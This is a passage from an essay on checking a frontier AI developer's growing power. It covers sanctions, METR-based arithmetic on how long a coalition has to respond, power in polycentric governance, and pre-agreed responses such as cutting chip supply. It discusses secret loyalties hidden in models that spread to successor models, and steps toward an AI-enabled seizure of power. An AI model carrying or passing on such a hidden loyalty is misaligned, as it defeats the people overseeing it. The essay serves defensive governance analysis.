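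Repeated dealings discourage cheating, since farmers who cheat their neighbours this year will need them next year. Frontier developers also deal repeatedly with customers, suppliers and regulators, so this condition mostly holds at present. It would fail for a leader that expected soon to be beyond punishment. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth $10 billion a year to a developer and that breaking it brings a single gain of $30 billion. If the others can punish a breach for the next ten years, breaking the agreement costs the developer $100 billion, so it keeps the agreement. If it expects them to lose that power in two years, a breach costs only $20 billion, so it does better by breaking the agreement now. Rivals who foresee this have a reason to stop cooperating even earlier, so the agreement can weaken well before the developer is beyond punishment.

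**Survivable first offences.** Graduated sanctions suit offences that a group can survive, unlike a breach of Shiwa's dikes in the drought. A successful seizure of power might leave nobody able to punish it, but most of the steps towards one are survivable. For example, an executive might first switch off the record of what he asks a model to do, or refuse to let an assessor see it. A secret loyalty in a model is harder to classify. It harms nobody when someone inserts it, but the model may pass it on to models it helps to build, and the army may end up using some of those.

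The penalties for these preparatory steps should therefore start much higher than a few pennies. There is some reason to think this would work, since Forethought suggests that many leaders might consider seizing power only if they had an easy opportunity. A safeguard would still stop such leaders even if a determined plotter could eventually remove it.

**Time to respond.** The water court meets every Thursday, and a canal changes very little in a week. AI changes much faster, so checking this condition takes some arithmetic.

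### How long a coalition has

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

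The first example is a six-month inquiry into a developer's strongest model. At this pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If the model could do 27-hour tasks when the inquiry began, its successor could do 86-hour tasks when the report came out. An accurate report might therefore describe a model the developer no longer uses. Even in the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, horizons would have grown by about 60 per cent.

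This does not mean that the developer becomes three times harder to restrain, because a time horizon measures ability at certain tasks, and the monitors' own AI may be improving just as quickly. The difficulty depends on how fast the developer gains on the coalition.

The second illustration therefore uses relative power. A coalition of rivals, governments and suppliers starts with four times a developer's power, and the developer's power relative to the coalition doubles every six months. The coalition has twice the developer's power after six months and equal power after 12, so it has 12 months to detect the problem, agree on a response and carry it out. More generally, if the coalition starts with *R* times the developer's power and the developer's relative power doubles every *d* months, the coalition has *d* × log₂*R* months.

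| Coalition's starting advantage | Relative power doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |

Recruiting enough allies to double the coalition's power adds only one doubling period, which is six months in the middle column. Halving the speed at which the developer gains ground doubles the time available. For a coalition that starts four times as strong as the developer and so has 12 months, that adds another 12 months, twice as much as doubling its own strength would. If members with half the coalition's power stay out, it loses six of its original 12 months.

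The developer's relative power doubles every six months only if the developer is improving considerably faster than the coalition. If the coalition's own power doubles every 12 months, for example, the developer's must double every four. If both improve at the same rate, the coalition keeps its advantage. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not show that Anthropic is pulling ahead, because its rivals may have sped up too.

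Twelve months is a short time by the standards of the earlier cases. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the health portal, and most of that time passed before OpenAI knew. Peach Bottom kept running for 27 months after the first clear warning. The coalition's 12 months also begin when the developer starts to pull ahead, which may be long before anyone notices.

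The illustration may be too pessimistic in two respects. It treats power as a single quantity, while in practice the police may be able to switch off a data centre however clever the models inside it are. The developer's growth may also slow, for instance if it cannot get enough chips. But the illustration may also be too optimistic, because a coalition barely stronger than the developer may not want to risk a fight. If the coalition will act only while it has at least twice the developer's power, it has six months to act.

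### Centres that are equal only on paper

A list of rivals, regulators and assessors can make a system look balanced when one member dominates it. Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), argue that research on polycentric systems has mostly neglected this. They distinguish three kinds of power:

- **Power by design** is the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and hand out money.
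- **Pragmatic power** is the discretion of those who apply the rules, who may enforce them, interpret them generously or only pretend to comply.
- **Framing power** is the ability to influence how others see an issue and what they put on the agenda.

Their examples show how the second kind can defeat the first. A European Union directive commits member states to achieving good water quality through river basin plans. In some places, local officials sympathetic to farming used their discretion to weaken the standards. A United Nations scheme to protect forests in developing countries included safeguards for indigenous communities, but national governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" evaded these and took the carbon rights for themselves.

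Having many centres can even make such behaviour harder to notice. Morrison and colleagues cite research which found that having many institutions can protect a system, but can also let some actors manipulate it and hide what they have done. A system may "drift", meaning it fails to adapt when circumstances change, or somebody may convert it to a different purpose while its institutions look the same.

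A frontier developer could have all three kinds of power. It might help write the law, decide for itself how to interpret its safety plan, and describe any limit on its work as a gift to China. It could also tell regulators in Sacramento and Brussels that the other was already looking into a problem, and each might then believe the other was handling it. The regulators could prevent this by keeping a shared record of open cases and what each had promised to do.

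Unequal power can also help. Morrison and colleagues argue that a strong government or a new alliance can steer a scattered system towards a common goal, and they criticise the literature for treating powerful actors mainly as a threat. A large state could steer AI governance in this way by organising the smaller centres, provided they could still act without it.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* looks at another kind of inequality, between the companies that build AI and the people who use it. Cosmos, which trains and funds people who build AI, rejects proposals to replace the big developers with small models owned by communities. Such communities would need computers, common standards and someone to settle disputes, but they lack the money and legal authority to provide them. They would also have trouble deciding who belonged, and the people who came to meetings would seldom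 be typical of those affected.

The essay prefers that existing institutions govern AI use in the fields they know. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify doctors who rely on an unsafe tool. An insurer could charge more for cover, and a purchasing officer could decline to buy. A developer would then have to satisfy many bodies, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. But Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies.

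Hospitals and purchasing officers can hurt a developer as long as it needs their money. They have little power over a model that is not for sale, and neither does a regulator that controls access to a market. A developer with enough investors, or enough income from elsewhere, could also manage without these buyers. Checks on use are therefore worth having while the balance of power lasts, but they cannot restore it once it is lost.

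### Keeping the gap small

The other conditions get harder to meet as one developer pulls ahead, so the most direct remedy is to limit its lead. Such a limit might require the leading developer to pause, or to share its methods, whenever its best model was more than an agreed factor ahead of the third-best developer's. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed concern the distance between AI and human ability, so every developer could respect them while one held a long lead over the rest.

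The limit on a developer's lead should be a ratio of abilities rather than a number of months. At the current pace measured by METR, a six-month lead means time horizons about three times as long as a rival's. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would mean horizons ten times as long.

Requiring the leader to share its advances would have serious drawbacks. Weaker developers could stop spending on research and wait for the leader to share. The leader could hide its strongest model, so someone would have to inspect developers' computers. Competition law might forbid the arrangement unless legislators made an exception. Sharing would also spread dangerous abilities to more people. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists both the concentration of power among strong actors and "destructive chaos from weak actors" among the catastrophic risks of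 AI, and a measure that reduces the first can easily increase the second. Sharing only within a small group of well-guarded laboratories, as Bengio proposed in 2023, is probably the best compromise. If the leader paused instead, it would not spread dangerous abilities, but it would have to trust that no competitor outside the agreement was about to overtake it.

### Giving the checkers strong models

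Inspectors, legislators and rival developers will struggle to check work they can't understand, so they may need AI about as strong as the developer's. Komaitis's network of testing institutes would not provide such AI by itself. Komaitis says that not every country needs a laboratory that can build frontier models, and institutes without one would still depend on developers for access.

Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities.

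| What the AI is very good at | Who should have access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | So that no one can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find |
| Hacking | First, the people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching them | So that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them |
| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | So that no one can outmanoeuvre everybody else |
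| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | So that no one can arm a private force in secret |

If the checkers rely on the developer's own service for access to the model, the developer can cut them off during a dispute. They could instead run a copy on their own computers, but every extra copy increases the risk of theft. One compromise would be for two separate custodians to hold a sealed copy that they could open only together, and only if the developer withdrew access without good reason. They would have to replace it often, because at the current pace a copy six months old would have about a third of the latest model's time horizon.

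The copy might also share a secret loyalty with the original and give its users bad advice, so checkers should compare its answers with those of another developer's model. Forethought similarly recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Those suppliers must also use different developers' AI to design their products, because a developer they all relied on could subvert every system the army buys.

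### Deciding beforehand

A coalition that waits for a crisis before deciding how to respond will spend much of its time negotiating. In the second illustration, suppose the coalition needs four months to detect the problem, six to agree on a response and four to carry it out, for a total of 14 months, two more than it has. If the members agree on the response beforehand, and the six months of negotiation are replaced by one month to confirm the facts, they finish in nine months, while they are still about 1.4 times as strong as the developer.

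An agreement of this kind would specify both the breach and the response. For example, if a developer shut out its assessors or erased records of how its executives used its models, chip suppliers would stop deliveries, insurers would cancel its cover, and public bodies would switch to other companies' AI. The agreement would also serve the purpose Weingast saw in a constitution, because every member would know in advance what counted as a breach.

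A rival might raise a false alarm to damage a competitor, so at least two bodies with separate sources of evidence should have to confirm a breach before any response begins. The early steps should be easy to reverse, such as a pause in new chip deliveries. Stopping deliveries would not affect the chips a developer already had, so later steps would have to include cutting off electricity or closing data centres, which only governments can lawfully order.

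The plan must also work if the government sides with the developer. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, and a president who was part of the plot would not send police into the data centre. The plan should therefore assign some responses to people the president cannot dismiss, such as state officials, foreign chipmakers and the developer's rivals.

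All of these centres might hesitate to act against the developer. A chip supplier would lose a large customer, and a ministry that used the developer's AI for most of its work might be unable to function without it. Requiring members to put down deposits, which they forfeit if they fail to act, would help persuade the supplier. The ministry could practise by switching to a second company's models for one day a year, without warning its staff, to find out what stops working.
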